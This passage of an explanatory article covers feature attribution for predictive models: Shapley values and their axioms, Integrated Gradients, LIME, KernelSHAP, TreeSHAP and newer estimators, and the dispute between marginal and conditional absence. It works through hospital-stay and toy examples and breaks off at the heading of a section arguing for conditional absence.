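# Feature attribution: how scores for the drivers of a prediction are made, what they show, and how to check them against domain knowledge

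## What a feature attribution is

A predictive model is a rule, usually learned from past cases, that turns a set of inputs, called features, into a number, called the prediction. A feature may be a column such as age in a table of patients, a pixel in an image, or a word in a text. The prediction may be the chance that a patient has influenza, the price of a house, or the strength of the label "dog" for a photograph. A feature attribution splits one prediction among the features. It gives each one a signed number, its attribution score, intended to measure how far that feature moved the prediction up or down.

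*An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory* (Štrumbelj and Kononenko, 2010) gives an example from the passenger list of the Titanic. Across all passengers the chance of survival was 32%, but for one passenger the model predicted 67%. Only one feature, being female, has a positive score. Her third-class ticket has a negative score, and being an adult has a slightly negative one.

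A feature moves a prediction up or down from a starting point, here the 32%. The input, or set of inputs, that gives this starting point is called the reference, or "baseline" in many papers. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution relative to a reference. For a model F, an input x = (x₁, …, xₙ) and a reference x′, the attribution is a list of numbers (a₁, …, aₙ) in which aᵢ is the contribution of xᵢ to F(x). The paper uses a reference because people who blame a cause for an outcome make a comparison, at least implicitly, with a situation in which the cause was absent. Many methods also guarantee that the scores add up to F(x) − F(x′), the prediction minus the reference prediction. This property is called completeness, or efficiency in game theory.

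### A linear model, worked through

Take an invented model of how many days a patient will stay in hospital:

days = 1 + 0.05 × age + 1.5 × emergency + 0.4 × diagnoses

"Emergency" is 1 for an emergency admission and 0 for a planned one, and "diagnoses" counts the patient's other illnesses. An 80-year-old admitted as an emergency with two other illnesses gets a prediction of 1 + 4 + 1.5 + 0.8 = 7.3 days. The reference is the hospital's average patient, who is 60, has three other illnesses and has an "emergency" value of 0.4 because 40% of admissions are emergencies. The reference prediction is 5.8 days. Attribution divides the 1.5-day difference among the features, and each feature's score is its coefficient times its distance from the reference value.

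| Feature | Coefficient | Patient | Reference | Score (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age | 0.05 | 80 | 60 | +1.0 |
| Emergency | 1.5 | 1 | 0.4 | +0.9 |
| Diagnoses | 0.4 | 2 | 3 | −0.4 |

Age has the smallest coefficient and the largest score, because this patient is twenty years older than the reference. Diagnoses has a negative score even though every extra illness lengthens the predicted stay, because this patient has fewer illnesses than average. The scores change if the reference is instead an 80-year-old with no other illness who comes in for a planned operation, and whose predicted stay is 5.0 days. For the same model and patient, they become 0 for age, 1.5 for emergency and 0.8 for diagnoses.

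Coefficients and scores are thus useful for different purposes. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two investments, one returning 1.05 dollars per dollar invested and the other 10. These returns are the coefficients, and someone deciding where to put the next dollar should use them and choose the second investment. The scores are the amounts each investment contributed to the final capital. If 100,000 dollars went into the first and 1,000 into the second, the first contributed 105,000 dollars and the second 10,000.

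On a linear model, the main methods produce the same scores in different ways. A masking method replaces the patient's age with the reference value of 60, which lowers the prediction from 7.3 to 6.3, so age scores 1.0. A gradient method multiplies the slope of the prediction with respect to age, 0.05, by the 20 years between the reference and the patient's age. Integrated Gradients averages that slope along the straight line from the reference to the patient, which gives the same score because a linear model's slope is constant. A Shapley method switches the features from reference to patient one at a time, in all six possible orders, and averages the change in the prediction from each feature. For age, the change is 1.0 in every order. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, state this result as a general formula for independent features. LIME,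 which fits a small linear model to the predictions for partly masked copies of the input, also recovers these scores if masking restores the reference value and no penalty drops features from the fit.

Ancona and colleagues proved the agreement for five methods with a reference of zero: gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, one-at-a-time masking, and two methods that pass the prediction backward through a neural network, LRP and DeepLIFT. They also showed that in a linear model, the scores of any group of features add up to the effect of removing the whole group. In the hospital example, resetting age and emergency together lowers the prediction by 1.9 days, the sum of their scores of 1.0 and 0.9. None of the five methods can do this for every group unless the model behaves linearly. *Interpreting Interpretations* (2020) names two image methods, Grad-CAM and guided backpropagation,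 as exceptions to the agreement. A raw gradient is also an exception if the aim is to measure contributions, since it returns only the coefficient.

### One prediction and a whole dataset

The scores above are for one patient. A global ranking orders the features by importance over a whole dataset, usually by the average absolute value of their scores. Absolute values are necessary because positive and negative scores can cancel. In a linear model with the average patient as reference, each feature's signed scores sum to exactly zero over the dataset.

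Such a ranking is a poor guide to any single case. Suppose the hospital model had a fourth feature, a complication that affects one patient in a thousand and adds ten days. For a patient who has it, its score is 9.99 days, far above any other feature's. Its average size over all patients is about 0.02 days, which would put it near the bottom of a global ranking. Age may rank first globally and still have a score of zero for every patient who is exactly 60. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) make both points in *Why Should I Trust You?*. Their terms for the distinction, "local" and "global", are now standard, though Ancona and colleagues use them to distinguish a slope from a contribution.

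### Curves and interactions

The methods can disagree when the model is nonlinear. Sundararajan and colleagues use a function of one feature that rises from 0 to 1 as the feature does, then stays flat. The prediction is 1 higher at an input of 2 than at the reference input of 0, and the single feature must be responsible for the whole increase. Masking and Integrated Gradients both give it a score of 1. Gradient times input gives it a score of 0, because the curve is flat at 2 and the gradient there is zero.

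Interactions also cause trouble, because the features share an effect that none of them has alone. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) gives the example of the product x₁ × x₂ at the input (1, 1). With a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients and the Shapley method both give each feature ½. One-at-a-time masking gives each feature 1, because setting either to zero makes the product 0, so the scores add up to twice the prediction. With a reference of (1, 0), Integrated Gradients gives 0 to x₁ and 1 to x₂, because only x₂ differs from the reference.

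Even two methods that satisfy completeness and share a reference can disagree. For the function min(x₁, x₂), which returns the smaller of two numbers, at the input (1, 3) with a reference of (0, 0), Integrated Gradients gives x₁ all the credit and x₂ none, while the Shapley method gives each ½. Sundararajan and colleagues, who proposed Integrated Gradients, call preferring one result over the other somewhat subjective. That seems right, because the function does not determine how to divide the prediction's rise of 1 between the two inputs.

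### Three questions that users confuse

People who use attribution scores may want to know which features the model relies on, which ones carry information about the outcome in the data, or which ones cause the outcome. These questions have separate answers, and attribution methods address, at best, only the first.

Ribeiro and colleagues illustrate their method with a model that predicts flu. For one patient, sneezing and headache have positive scores, and the lack of fatigue counts against the diagnosis. If the scores are correct, the model relies on sneezing. Sneezing presumably also predicts flu in the patient records. But sneezing is an effect of flu, so stifling every sneeze would lower the model's prediction without making the patient any less ill.

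How much a model relies on a feature can also differ from how much information the feature carries. If the records hold each patient's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, the two columns carry identical information, yet a model can use one and ignore the other. Masking the ignored column then won't change the predictions. A model can also rely heavily on a feature that is no clue to who is ill by itself, such as a thermometer's known error, which a good model subtracts from the thermometer's reading. Statisticians call such a feature a suppressor.

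A model can rely on a feature that is informative in its dataset and still be a bad model. In a real case, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to separate newsgroup messages about Christianity from messages about atheism, and it was right on 94% of the messages held back for testing. For one message, the words with high scores included "Posting", "Host" and "Re". "Posting" occurs in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belong to the atheism group, but the word has no connection with either subject. A feature that predicts the outcome for a reason that will not hold in use is called a shortcut. The test score could not reveal this shortcut because the test messages came from the same collection. The attribution listed the words the classifier relied on, but judging whether they were relevant required a reader who knew what they meant.

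### Where the methods came from

The oldest root of feature attribution is in game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proved that only one rule for dividing a group's joint winnings satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, described a player's share as a measure of "expected marginal worth to a coalition formed at random". Štrumbelj and Kononenko replaced the players with features. General-purpose methods at the time masked one feature at a time, and they showed how this fails on the expression "1 OR 1". If either 1 is hidden, the answer is still certain to be 1, so both inputs appear irrelevant. Their method also considers hiding both, which lowers the chance of a 1 to ¾, and credits each input with half of the remaining ¼.

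Image researchers started from the linear model instead. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) observed that the size of a linear model's weights shows which pixels matter. They treated a deep network as roughly linear near a given image and ranked the pixels by the size of the gradient, which takes a single backward pass to compute. LIME followed in 2016 as a method for any classifier. A year later, Lundberg and Lee showed that six existing methods, including LIME and DeepLIFT, all describe a prediction as a base value plus one term per feature, and that only Shapley's division satisfies three conditions they thought desirable. They called the resulting scores SHAP. Sundararajan and colleagues introduced Integrated Gradients the same year and noted that it matches a cost-sharing rule that Robert Aumann and Shapley published in 1974.

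### The choices behind every score

Sarpong and Commey trace the disagreements between methods to five choices. They think every method involves at least one of these choices, though none involves all five. Researchers often publish scores without saying which choices they made.

One choice is how to represent an absent feature. Most models need a value for every feature, so the method must fill in the missing ones. In the hospital model, a missing age could be drawn from any other patient, or only from patients with a similar number of illnesses. If older patients tend to have more illnesses, these two options give different scores, even though the model is linear. The rule that determines the model's output when only some features are present is called the value function. Another choice is the reference, and changing it can reorder the features, as in the hospital example.

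Methods that add up changes between the reference and the input also need a path from one to the other. For a smooth model, the total depends only on the two endpoints, but how it is divided among the features depends on the path. This explains the disagreement over min(x₁, x₂). Integrated Gradients follows the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 3), where x₁ is always the smaller number, so every change in the output comes from x₁. The Shapley method moves one feature at a time and averages over both orders. In each order, the feature that moves last gets all the credit.

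LIME and similar methods require a choice of neighbourhood, meaning which altered copies of the input to try and how much weight to give each. LRP and DeepLIFT depend on a propagation rule, which fixes how each unit of a network passes its share of the prediction back to the units that feed it. This rule can make the scores depend on how the network is built. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that either method may give different scores to two networks with identical outputs for every possible input.

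An analyst must make two further decisions before running any method, and Sarpong and Commey include both in a checklist for published studies. The first is which output to explain. When Simonyan and colleagues generated images typical of a class, they used the network's raw score for that class instead of its probability, because a probability can also rise when the scores of the other classes fall. The second is what counts as one feature. A photograph can be divided into pixels or into a few dozen patches, and scores for pixels are not comparable with scores for patches unless the study states which pixels make up each patch.

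## How Shapley scores divide a prediction and how they are computed

Shapley scores come from a game in which the players are features and any group of features is a coalition. The value function v assigns each coalition S a number v(S), which is the reference prediction when S is empty and the prediction being explained when S contains every feature. The arithmetic below is the same for any method of filling in the features outside S.

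### A game with two features

Suppose a model has features A and B, with v(none) = 10, v(A) = 30, v(B) = 20 and v(A and B) = 70. The prediction exceeds the reference prediction by 60 points, which must be divided between A and B. A feature's marginal contribution is the change in v when it joins a coalition. If A joins first, it contributes 30 − 10 = 20, and B then contributes 70 − 30 = 40. If B joins first, it contributes 10 and A contributes 50. A feature's Shapley score is the average of its marginal contributions over all possible orders.

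| Order of joining | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| A, then B | 20 | 50 |
| B, then A | 50 | 10 |
| Average (the Shapley score) | 35 | 25 |

With d features there are d! orders, but a feature's marginal contribution depends only on which features are already present, and not on how they got there. Grouping the orders accordingly gives the usual formula, in which N is the set of all features:

φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N without i of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

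The first bracket is the share of orders in which exactly the members of S come before feature i. With three features, this share is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 for each of the two coalitions of one feature, and 1/3 when S contains both other features. Each coalition size therefore has the same total weight. Musco and Witter (2024) use this fact in *Provably Accurate Shapley Value Estimation via Leverage Score Sampling* to sample coalitions more efficiently.

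### The axioms and what uniqueness establishes

Shapley's theorem is that only this division satisfies four axioms:

- Completeness: the scores add up to v(N) − v(none).
- Symmetry: two features that contribute equally to every coalition get equal scores.
- Null player: a feature that never changes v gets a score of zero.
- Additivity: if a game is the sum of two games, each feature's score is the sum of its scores in the two.

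The axioms determine the scores because any game can be written as a fixed starting amount plus a set of simple pieces, one for each coalition T. Each piece adds α(T) if all members of T are present and nothing otherwise. The example has a starting amount of 10, a piece that adds 20 when A is present, one that adds 10 when B is present, and one that adds 30 when both are present. In each piece, the null-player axiom gives nothing to features outside T, symmetry gives the members equal shares, and completeness makes those shares add up to α(T). Each member therefore gets α(T) divided by the size of T. By additivity, a feature's score is the sum of its shares from all the pieces, so A's score is 20 + 30/2 = 35. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (Fumagalli, Butler and colleagues, 2026) uses this formula to compute scores from a fitted model.

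So anyone who accepts the four axioms and a particular v must accept these scores, but the theorem does not help to choose v. *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues, 2026) compares eight definitions of Shapley scores that differ only in how they represent absent features, and each is the unique solution for its own game. Even the null-player axiom is about v, so whether a feature that the model ignores counts as a null player depends on how the absent features are filled in.

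The theorem also doesn't show that the axioms suit a given purpose. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (Witter, Liu and Musco, 2025) describes a family of scores that satisfy every axiom except completeness. One member, the Banzhaf value, gives all coalitions equal weight. If a game's payoff is 1 when all three features are present and 0 otherwise, each feature has a Shapley score of 1/3 and a Banzhaf value of 1/4, so the Banzhaf values leave a quarter of the payoff unassigned. This might not matter to someone who only wants to rank features.

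The uniqueness theorem applies to methods that compute scores only from the 2^d values of v. Integrated Gradients also uses points between the reference and the input, so its different split of min(x₁, x₂) does not contradict the theorem.

### What the equal split hides

In the example, adding A raises the output by either 20 or 50, so A's score of 35 matches neither change. The scores would be the same if v(A) were 45 and v(B) were 35, in which case A would always add 35 and B would always add 25. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell whether the model adds two separate effects or whether half of the 60-point rise requires both features.

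A feature's opposing effects can cancel. If v is 0 with neither A nor B, 10 with either one alone and 0 with both, then each feature adds 10 when it joins first and removes 10 when it joins second. Both score zero, although either can move the prediction by 10. Null players are therefore not the only features that score zero.

Shapley interaction scores report the joint effect separately. For two features i and j, the basic quantity is v(i and j) − v(i) − v(j) + v(none), which is 70 − 30 − 20 + 10 = 30 in the example. When there are other features, the score is the weighted average of this difference over every coalition S of the others already present, with weights |S|! (d − |S| − 2)! / (d − 1)!. The widely used SHAP software arranges the results in a square table. Each pair's interaction is split equally between the pair's two cells, and the diagonal holds the rest of each feature's own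 score.

| | A | B | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| B | 15 | 10 | 25 |

The rows still add up to the Shapley scores, and the table now shows that the two features interact. Interactions among three or more features cause the same difficulty for the table that pairwise interactions cause for single scores. Suppose a game pays 30 only when three features are all present. Each feature scores 10 and each pair has an interaction score of 15, so the diagonal entries are 10 − 15 = −5, a negative "main effect" for features that have no effect alone. Triples can have their own scores, but a model with 101 features has 166,650 triples, compared with 5,050 pairs.

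### Sampling random orders

Exact scores require v for every coalition, which means 8 values for the three-feature hospital model, about a million for 20 features and more than 10¹⁸ for 60. Each value may require many model runs, because v(S) is often an average over a set of reference rows. With 100 such rows, explaining one prediction from 20 features takes about 100 million model runs.

Permutation sampling is the most direct way to reduce the cost:

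1. Draw a random order of the features.
2. Start with no features present and add them one at a time in that order, recording how much v changes at each step.
3. Repeat with new orders, and average the changes recorded for each feature.

Completeness holds exactly even after one order, because the changes along it add up to v(N) − v(none). The individual scores are approximate but correct on average, and the spread of the recorded changes gives a standard error for each. In the two-feature game, A's change is either 20 or 50, with a standard deviation of 15, so the standard error is 1.5 after 100 random orders and 0.75 after 400.

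Running each order backwards as well improves the estimate with little extra computation. If A joins first in one direction, it joins last in the other, and the average of its two contributions is exactly 35. This method gives exact scores for any game in which features interact only in pairs.

### KernelSHAP: scores from a regression

KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee proposed in the paper that introduced SHAP, gets all the scores at once by fitting an additive model to the game. It looks for numbers x₁, …, x_d such that v(none) plus the numbers of the features present comes as close as possible to v(S). It minimises

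Σ over S of w(|S|) × [ v(S) − v(none) − Σ xᵢ for i in S ]²

subject to the xᵢ adding up to v(N) − v(none). The weight for a coalition of size s is

w(s) = 1 / [ C(d, s) × s × (d − s) ]

where C(d, s) is the number of coalitions of that size. Lundberg and Lee's version has an extra factor of d − 1, which does not affect the solution. With four features, the weight is 1/12 for coalitions of one or three features and 1/24 for pairs. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full coalitions, which is why they enter as constraints. Some software substitutes a very large weight instead, which Fumagalli and colleagues describe as numerically unstable.

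If the regression covers every coalition, its solution is exactly the Shapley scores. In the two-feature game, the coalitions {A} and {B} have equal weight. Scores of 20 and 10 would fit them perfectly but add up to 30, and the constraint requires 60. Least squares adds half of the missing 30 to each score, giving 35 and 25. The missing 30 is the interaction between A and B, which an additive model can't represent, so the fitted scores are each 15 above the values of {A} and {B}.

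In practice KernelSHAP draws a sample of coalitions, with probabilities proportional to w, and solves the regression on the sample. Every evaluation of v then helps to estimate every feature's score. The scores still satisfy completeness exactly, but they are approximate and slightly biased. They converge to the true scores as the sample grows. According to *Shapley Values* (2025), a sample gives exact scores when the game is additive and the sampled coalitions are varied enough to determine all the coefficients. Otherwise, the further the game is from additive, the larger the error tends to be.

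A single run of KernelSHAP returns scores without estimating their error. *Improving KernelSHAP* (Covert and Lee, 2020) presents a variant that updates a standard error for every score as it samples, and stops when the largest standard error is a small enough fraction of the gap between the highest and lowest scores. This variant is unbiased, but Musco and Witter report that it is less accurate than ordinary KernelSHAP for the same number of evaluations. The alternative is to run ordinary KernelSHAP several times with different random seeds and measure how much the scores vary, which multiplies the computation.

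### Which coalitions to sample

KernelSHAP's sampling probabilities are a rule of thumb. Musco and Witter replaced them with leverage scores, which measure how much each row of a regression can influence the fit. Calculating these scores for 2^d rows would normally be infeasible, but they proved that a coalition of size s has a leverage score of 1 / C(d, s). Their method, Leverage SHAP, therefore only has to pick a size between 1 and d − 1, with all sizes equally likely, and then pick a random coalition of that size. With 100 features, KernelSHAP draws single-feature coalitions about 25 times as often as coalitions of 50, while Leverage SHAP draws both sizes equally often.

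The method guarantees that its fit is very likely to be nearly as good as a fit to all coalitions, with a number of evaluations that grows only slightly faster than the number of features. The guarantee also limits the error of the scores themselves, but this limit depends on how far the game is from additive, which would take all 2^d evaluations to know exactly. The guarantee therefore describes how the error shrinks with more sampling, but does not give an error bar for a particular explanation.

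Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on eight datasets with tree models, whose exact scores can be computed quickly. They divided the squared error of the estimated scores by the squared size of the true scores. On Communities, the dataset where all the methods did worst, the mean error with ten evaluations per feature was 0.118 for basic KernelSHAP, 0.023 for the optimised version in the SHAP software, and 0.014 for Leverage SHAP. The square roots of these figures give typical errors of about 34%, 15% and 12% of the overall size of the scores. Ten evaluations per feature is therefore rather few for a dataset like this, whichever method is used.

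Much of the gain over basic KernelSHAP comes from paired sampling, which pairs every sampled coalition with its complement, the coalition of all the other features. In Musco and Witter's tests, pairing reduced the error by a factor of about four or more.

Fumagalli and colleagues explain why paired sampling works. Any game is the sum of an odd part, [v(S) − v(complement of S)] / 2, and an even part, [v(S) + v(complement of S)] / 2, and Shapley scores depend only on the odd part. In the two-feature game, the odd part is −30 with no features, 5 with A, −5 with B and 30 with both. A adds 35 whether it joins first or second, and B always adds 25. In the even part, A's contributions are −15 and +15, which cancel. Paired sampling separates the two parts, so the regression doesn't have to fit the even part, which cannot affect the scores.

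### Exact scores for trees

Tree ensembles, which combine the outputs of many decision trees, are among the most common models for tabular data. TreeSHAP computes their Shapley scores exactly without enumerating the coalitions, largely by using additivity. An ensemble's output is the sum of its trees' outputs, and a tree's output is the sum of its leaves' contributions, which are all zero except for the leaf that the case reaches. TreeSHAP can therefore compute the scores for each leaf separately and add them up.

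With a single reference row, the method checks each feature on the path to a leaf. Let p be the number of features for which only the patient's value leads towards the leaf, and r the number for which only the reference value does. A coalition reaches the leaf only if it contains all of the first group and none of the second. If the leaf's value is c, the Shapley formula then reduces to

- + c × (p − 1)! r! / (p + r)! for each feature in the first group
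- − c × p! (r − 1)! / (p + r)! for each feature in the second group

In an invented example, a decision tree predicts 9 days in hospital for emergency patients over 70, 6 days for other patients over 70, and 5 days for everyone else. The patient is an 80-year-old emergency case, and the reference is a 60-year-old with a planned admission.

| Leaf | Age | Emergency |
|---|---|---|
| Over 70, emergency: 9 days | +4.5 | +4.5 |
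| Over 70, planned: 6 days | +3.0 | −3.0 |
| 70 or under: 5 days | −5.0 | 0 |
| Total | +2.5 | +1.5 |

The total of 4 days is the prediction of 9 minus the reference prediction of 5. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can join gives the same scores. The amount of computation grows with the number of leaves and the length of their paths instead of with 2^d. With many reference rows, the method repeats the calculation for each row and averages the results.

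These scores have no sampling error, but they are exact only for the chosen value function and reference rows. They divide the sum of the trees' outputs among the features. Many classifiers convert that sum into a probability, and the leaf-by-leaf calculation does not apply to the probability.

### When exact computation is possible

*On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values* (Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues, 2025) shows which models allow such shortcuts. For linear regression, decision trees and ensembles that add up their trees' outputs, exact scores take polynomial time, meaning the time grows as a fixed power of the problem's size. This is true with a single reference or with marginal absence, which ignores the values of the present features when filling in the absent ones, even for some data distributions in which features depend on each other in complicated ways.

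Conditional absence, which takes account of the values of the present features, is much harder to compute. If the features are independent, it gives the same scores as marginal absence and is just as fast. If the distribution comes from a dataset, exact scores are NP-hard even for a single decision tree, so no known algorithm is fast in every case. Ensembles whose trees vote for a class are hard under both kinds of absence, and so are neural networks, even with one fixed reference. Musco and Witter note that even approximating the scores with a guaranteed small percentage error is NP-hard.

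These results are about the worst case, and particular networks can be easier. In *Verified SHAP*, Boetius, Bassan and colleagues (2026) compute guaranteed upper and lower bounds on a neural network's scores. Their algorithm, VeriSHAP, starts with all the coalitions in one group and calculates limits on the network's output across the whole group. It then repeatedly splits groups into coalitions that contain a given feature and coalitions that don't, which tightens the limits. If the limits for a group meet, the algorithm doesn't need to examine its coalitions separately.

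VeriSHAP found the exact scores for one image of a handwritten digit, divided into 64 patches, in 34 seconds. There were more than 10¹⁹ coalitions, but the output was constant across very many of them. On tabular data, plain enumeration was faster up to 20 features but ran out of memory beyond that, while VeriSHAP found exact scores for up to 25 features, in about five minutes. For a network with 60 features, it took 13 seconds to narrow every score to within 10% of the network's output. It produced no useful bounds on three other datasets with fewer than 60 features, so the number of features doesn't reliably predict whether it will work.

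Bounds are a much stronger way of showing the error than repeated sampling, and they are sometimes faster to compute. On a mushroom dataset, Boetius and colleagues needed 346 seconds to repeat KernelSHAP 100 times at the largest sample size that fitted in memory, while VeriSHAP computed the exact scores in 25 seconds.

### The best estimators of 2025 and 2026

Most of the recent progress comes from replacing KernelSHAP's additive fit with a more flexible one. *PolySHAP* (2026) adds interaction terms to the regression and converts the result back into Shapley scores. The number of possible terms grows quickly with the number of features, so this is practical mainly when there are few features.

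Regression MSR, from Witter and colleagues, fits a model such as a set of boosted trees to the sampled values of v. It computes the exact Shapley scores of this substitute, then uses random sampling to estimate a correction for the difference between the substitute and v. The correction makes the scores converge to the correct scores for v even if the trees fit badly. With 40 evaluations per feature, the tree version's mean relative squared error over eight datasets was 0.000135, compared with 0.00046 for Leverage SHAP, 0.00088 for KernelSHAP and 0.0015 for permutation sampling.

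OddSHAP uses boosted trees only to find the important interactions, then fits a regression that contains just the odd part of the game. Fumagalli and colleagues, who developed it, compared eleven estimators on eight games. OddSHAP had the best average rank, at 1.5, followed by Regression MSR at 2.6 and Leverage SHAP at 3.25. The table gives the mean squared error on four of the games, in units of 0.00001, with roughly 75 to 110 evaluations per feature. Errors can be compared only within a column.

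| Estimator | Language model, 14 words | Image model, 16 patches | Boosted trees, 30 features | Boosted trees, 79 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation sampling | 62 | 12 | 11 | 350 |
| Leverage SHAP | 7.7 | 3.5 | 3.2 | 62 |
| Regression MSR | 3.1 | 1.0 | 30 | 24 |
| OddSHAP | 4.6 | 1.3 | 0.42 | 5.8 |
| Fractional factorial design | 160 | 53 | 0.064 | not run |

The method in the last row evaluates a fixed set of coalitions and assumes that features never interact in groups of five or more. Of the five methods, it is the best on the 30-feature tree model and the worst on both neural networks, where Fumagalli and colleagues found that such interactions are common.

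That contrast is a reason for caution about the whole literature. Exact scores are easiest to get for trees, so researchers test estimators mostly on trees, and success there may not carry over to other models. In Witter and colleagues' experiments, the models with 30 or more features were random forests, which presumably suits a method that approximates the game with trees. The method also did well on some small neural networks, but when Boetius and colleagues tested it on larger networks using their exact scores, its accuracy varied greatly between datasets. Leverage SHAP's advantage over KernelSHAP also held in that test.

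*ShapleyOG* (Rundel, Witter and colleagues, 2026) introduces the newest estimator, which uses the evaluations made so far to choose the next coalitions. It fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that predicts v for coalitions not yet evaluated and estimates the uncertainty of each prediction. It then evaluates the coalition and complement that should most reduce the uncertainty about the scores. In tests on 15 games with 13 to 111 features, its average rank among seven estimators was between 1.3 and 1.5 at every budget from 256 to 8,192 evaluations, while OddSHAP's was between 2.0 and 2.6. It needed as few as half the evaluations to reach the same accuracy. Other methods beat it on a few small games, and the authors do not yet know why.

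ShapleyOG can take up to about a quarter of an hour to choose coalitions for 8,192 evaluations of a large game. This is worthwhile if each evaluation takes a tenth of a second or more, but at a hundredth of a second, OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. ShapleyOG also returns an uncertainty for every score without repeated runs, although that uncertainty is only as reliable as the Gaussian process's approximation of the game.

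The gains from flexible fits depend on having enough evaluations. With fewer than ten evaluations per feature, OddSHAP uses the scores from its boosted trees and skips the regression that makes it converge. Witter and colleagues found their tree version less accurate than KernelSHAP when evaluations were scarce.

### Learning to output scores directly

All of these methods start the computation again for each prediction, which is too slow for a system that must explain thousands of decisions an hour. Amortised estimators such as FastSHAP (Jethani et al., 2022) instead use a second model, trained in advance, that takes an input and returns the scores for all its features in one pass.

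Oliveira e Silva and colleagues train their version to minimise the KernelSHAP regression error averaged over many inputs, instead of minimising it separately for each one, so no one has to compute correct scores beforehand. The resulting scores satisfy completeness by construction but are otherwise approximate, and their error includes whatever the second model failed to learn as well as the usual sampling error.

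Comparing the scores with those from a slower method on a sample of cases shows this error. Oliveira e Silva and colleagues did this with heavily sampled KernelSHAP, using data on credit, income, maternal health and card fraud. Of the eight definitions of the reference, zero gave the best agreement, and with it the amortised scores picked the same top feature as KernelSHAP in 90% of cases. That may be good enough for monitoring a system as a whole. But the fast scores have no standard error, so the only way to find out whether a single case is in the other 10% is to run the slower method on it.

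## What it means for a feature to be absent

The value function depends on how a method fills in the absent features, and three rules are common. In the formulas, f is the model, x is the input being explained, S is the set of present features, "rest" is the other features, and X is a random row of data.

- Fixed reference: v(S) = f(x_S, x′_rest). Absent features take their values from one chosen input x′.
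- Marginal absence: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) ]. Absent features take their values from random rows, whatever the present features are, and the method averages the predictions.
- Conditional absence: v(S) = E[ f(x_S, X_rest) | X_S = x_S ]. The method averages only over rows that match the present features.

Suppose only the age of the 80-year-old hospital patient is present. Marginal absence takes the other two features from random patients, which gives 1 + 4 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 6.8 days. Conditional absence takes them only from other 80-year-olds. If those patients average four other illnesses instead of three, but are no more likely to be emergencies, the result is 7.2 days, and age gets some credit for the illnesses that tend to come with it.

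If the features are independent, the present values carry no information about the absent ones, so marginal and conditional absence give the same scores. *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* (Sundararajan and Najmi, 2019) proves this. If the model is also linear, a fixed reference at the average input gives those scores too. Many papers call marginal absence "interventional" or "off-manifold" and conditional absence "observational" or "on-manifold". The manifold is the region of possible inputs where real cases lie.

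### A feature and its copy

*Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) shows how the rules differ with a small example. The model is f(x₁, x₂) = x₁, so it ignores x₂. In the data, x₂ always equals x₁, and each is 0 or 1 with equal probability. The input is (1, 1).

| Features present | v, marginal | v, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1/2 | 1/2 |
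| x₁ only | 1 | 1 |
| x₂ only | 1/2 | 1 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

The two rules give different results only when x₂ is present and x₁ is absent. Marginal absence draws x₁ at random, so predictions of 0 and 1 average to 1/2. Conditional absence uses only rows where x₂ is 1. Since x₁ is also 1 in those rows, the prediction is 1. Under marginal absence, x₁ adds 1/2 in either order, so x₁ scores 1/2 and x₂ scores 0. Under conditional absence, whichever feature is added first adds 1/2 and the other adds nothing, so each scores 1/4 when averaged over the two orders.

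Marginal absence requires running the model on (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. That is harmless for a formula this simple, but a trained model's output on impossible inputs may be arbitrary. Conditional absence avoids such inputs but gives credit to a feature the model never uses. The null-player axiom allows this because adding x₂ changes v.

Some methods draw each absent feature from a different row, which breaks the links among the absent features too. Sundararajan and Najmi show that this can even change the total that the scores divide. For the model x₁ × x₂ on the same data, separate draws lower the average prediction from 1/2 to 1/4.

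### The case for marginal absence

The dispute began with a mismatch between SHAP's definition and its implementation. Lundberg and Lee defined the scores with conditional absence, but assumed independent features to make the computation feasible, so KernelSHAP uses marginal absence in practice. Other researchers tried to approximate the conditional version more closely. Janzing and colleagues argue that this effort was misguided because marginal absence was already the right definition.

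They distinguish a feature in the world from the number entered into the model. A patient's age may affect how many illnesses they have, but typing a different age into the model does not change the number in the "diagnoses" field. The marginal formula gives exactly the effect of setting some inputs while leaving the others alone. It requires no causal knowledge beyond the fact that the inputs determine the output.

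The experiments in the same paper add little to this argument because they are circular. They use linear models and measure how close each kind of score comes to the coefficient times the feature's distance from its mean. Marginal scores come closer, but for a linear model they equal that quantity by definition.

Sundararajan and Najmi give further reasons to distrust conditional scores. They fitted a linear model to data on 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. Conditional absence gave non-zero scores to the other seven as well. Adding a tiny amount of noise to the data was also enough to give every feature the same score. This happens when no other patient shares any exact value with the patient whose prediction is being explained, because the first feature added then always narrows the data to that one patient and gets all the credit. Counting near matches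 as matches helps, but then the scores depend on how near a match has to be.

Even the sign of a conditional score can mislead someone who wants to know how the model works. Another of their examples is the model 100x₁ + x₂, with data in which (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1) are equally common. Raising x₂ always raises the prediction, but the score of x₂ is about +16 at (1, 0) and about −8 at (1, 1). This happens because x₂ = 0 occurs only with x₁ = 1, so x₂ = 0 is evidence of a high prediction.

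### The case for conditional absence

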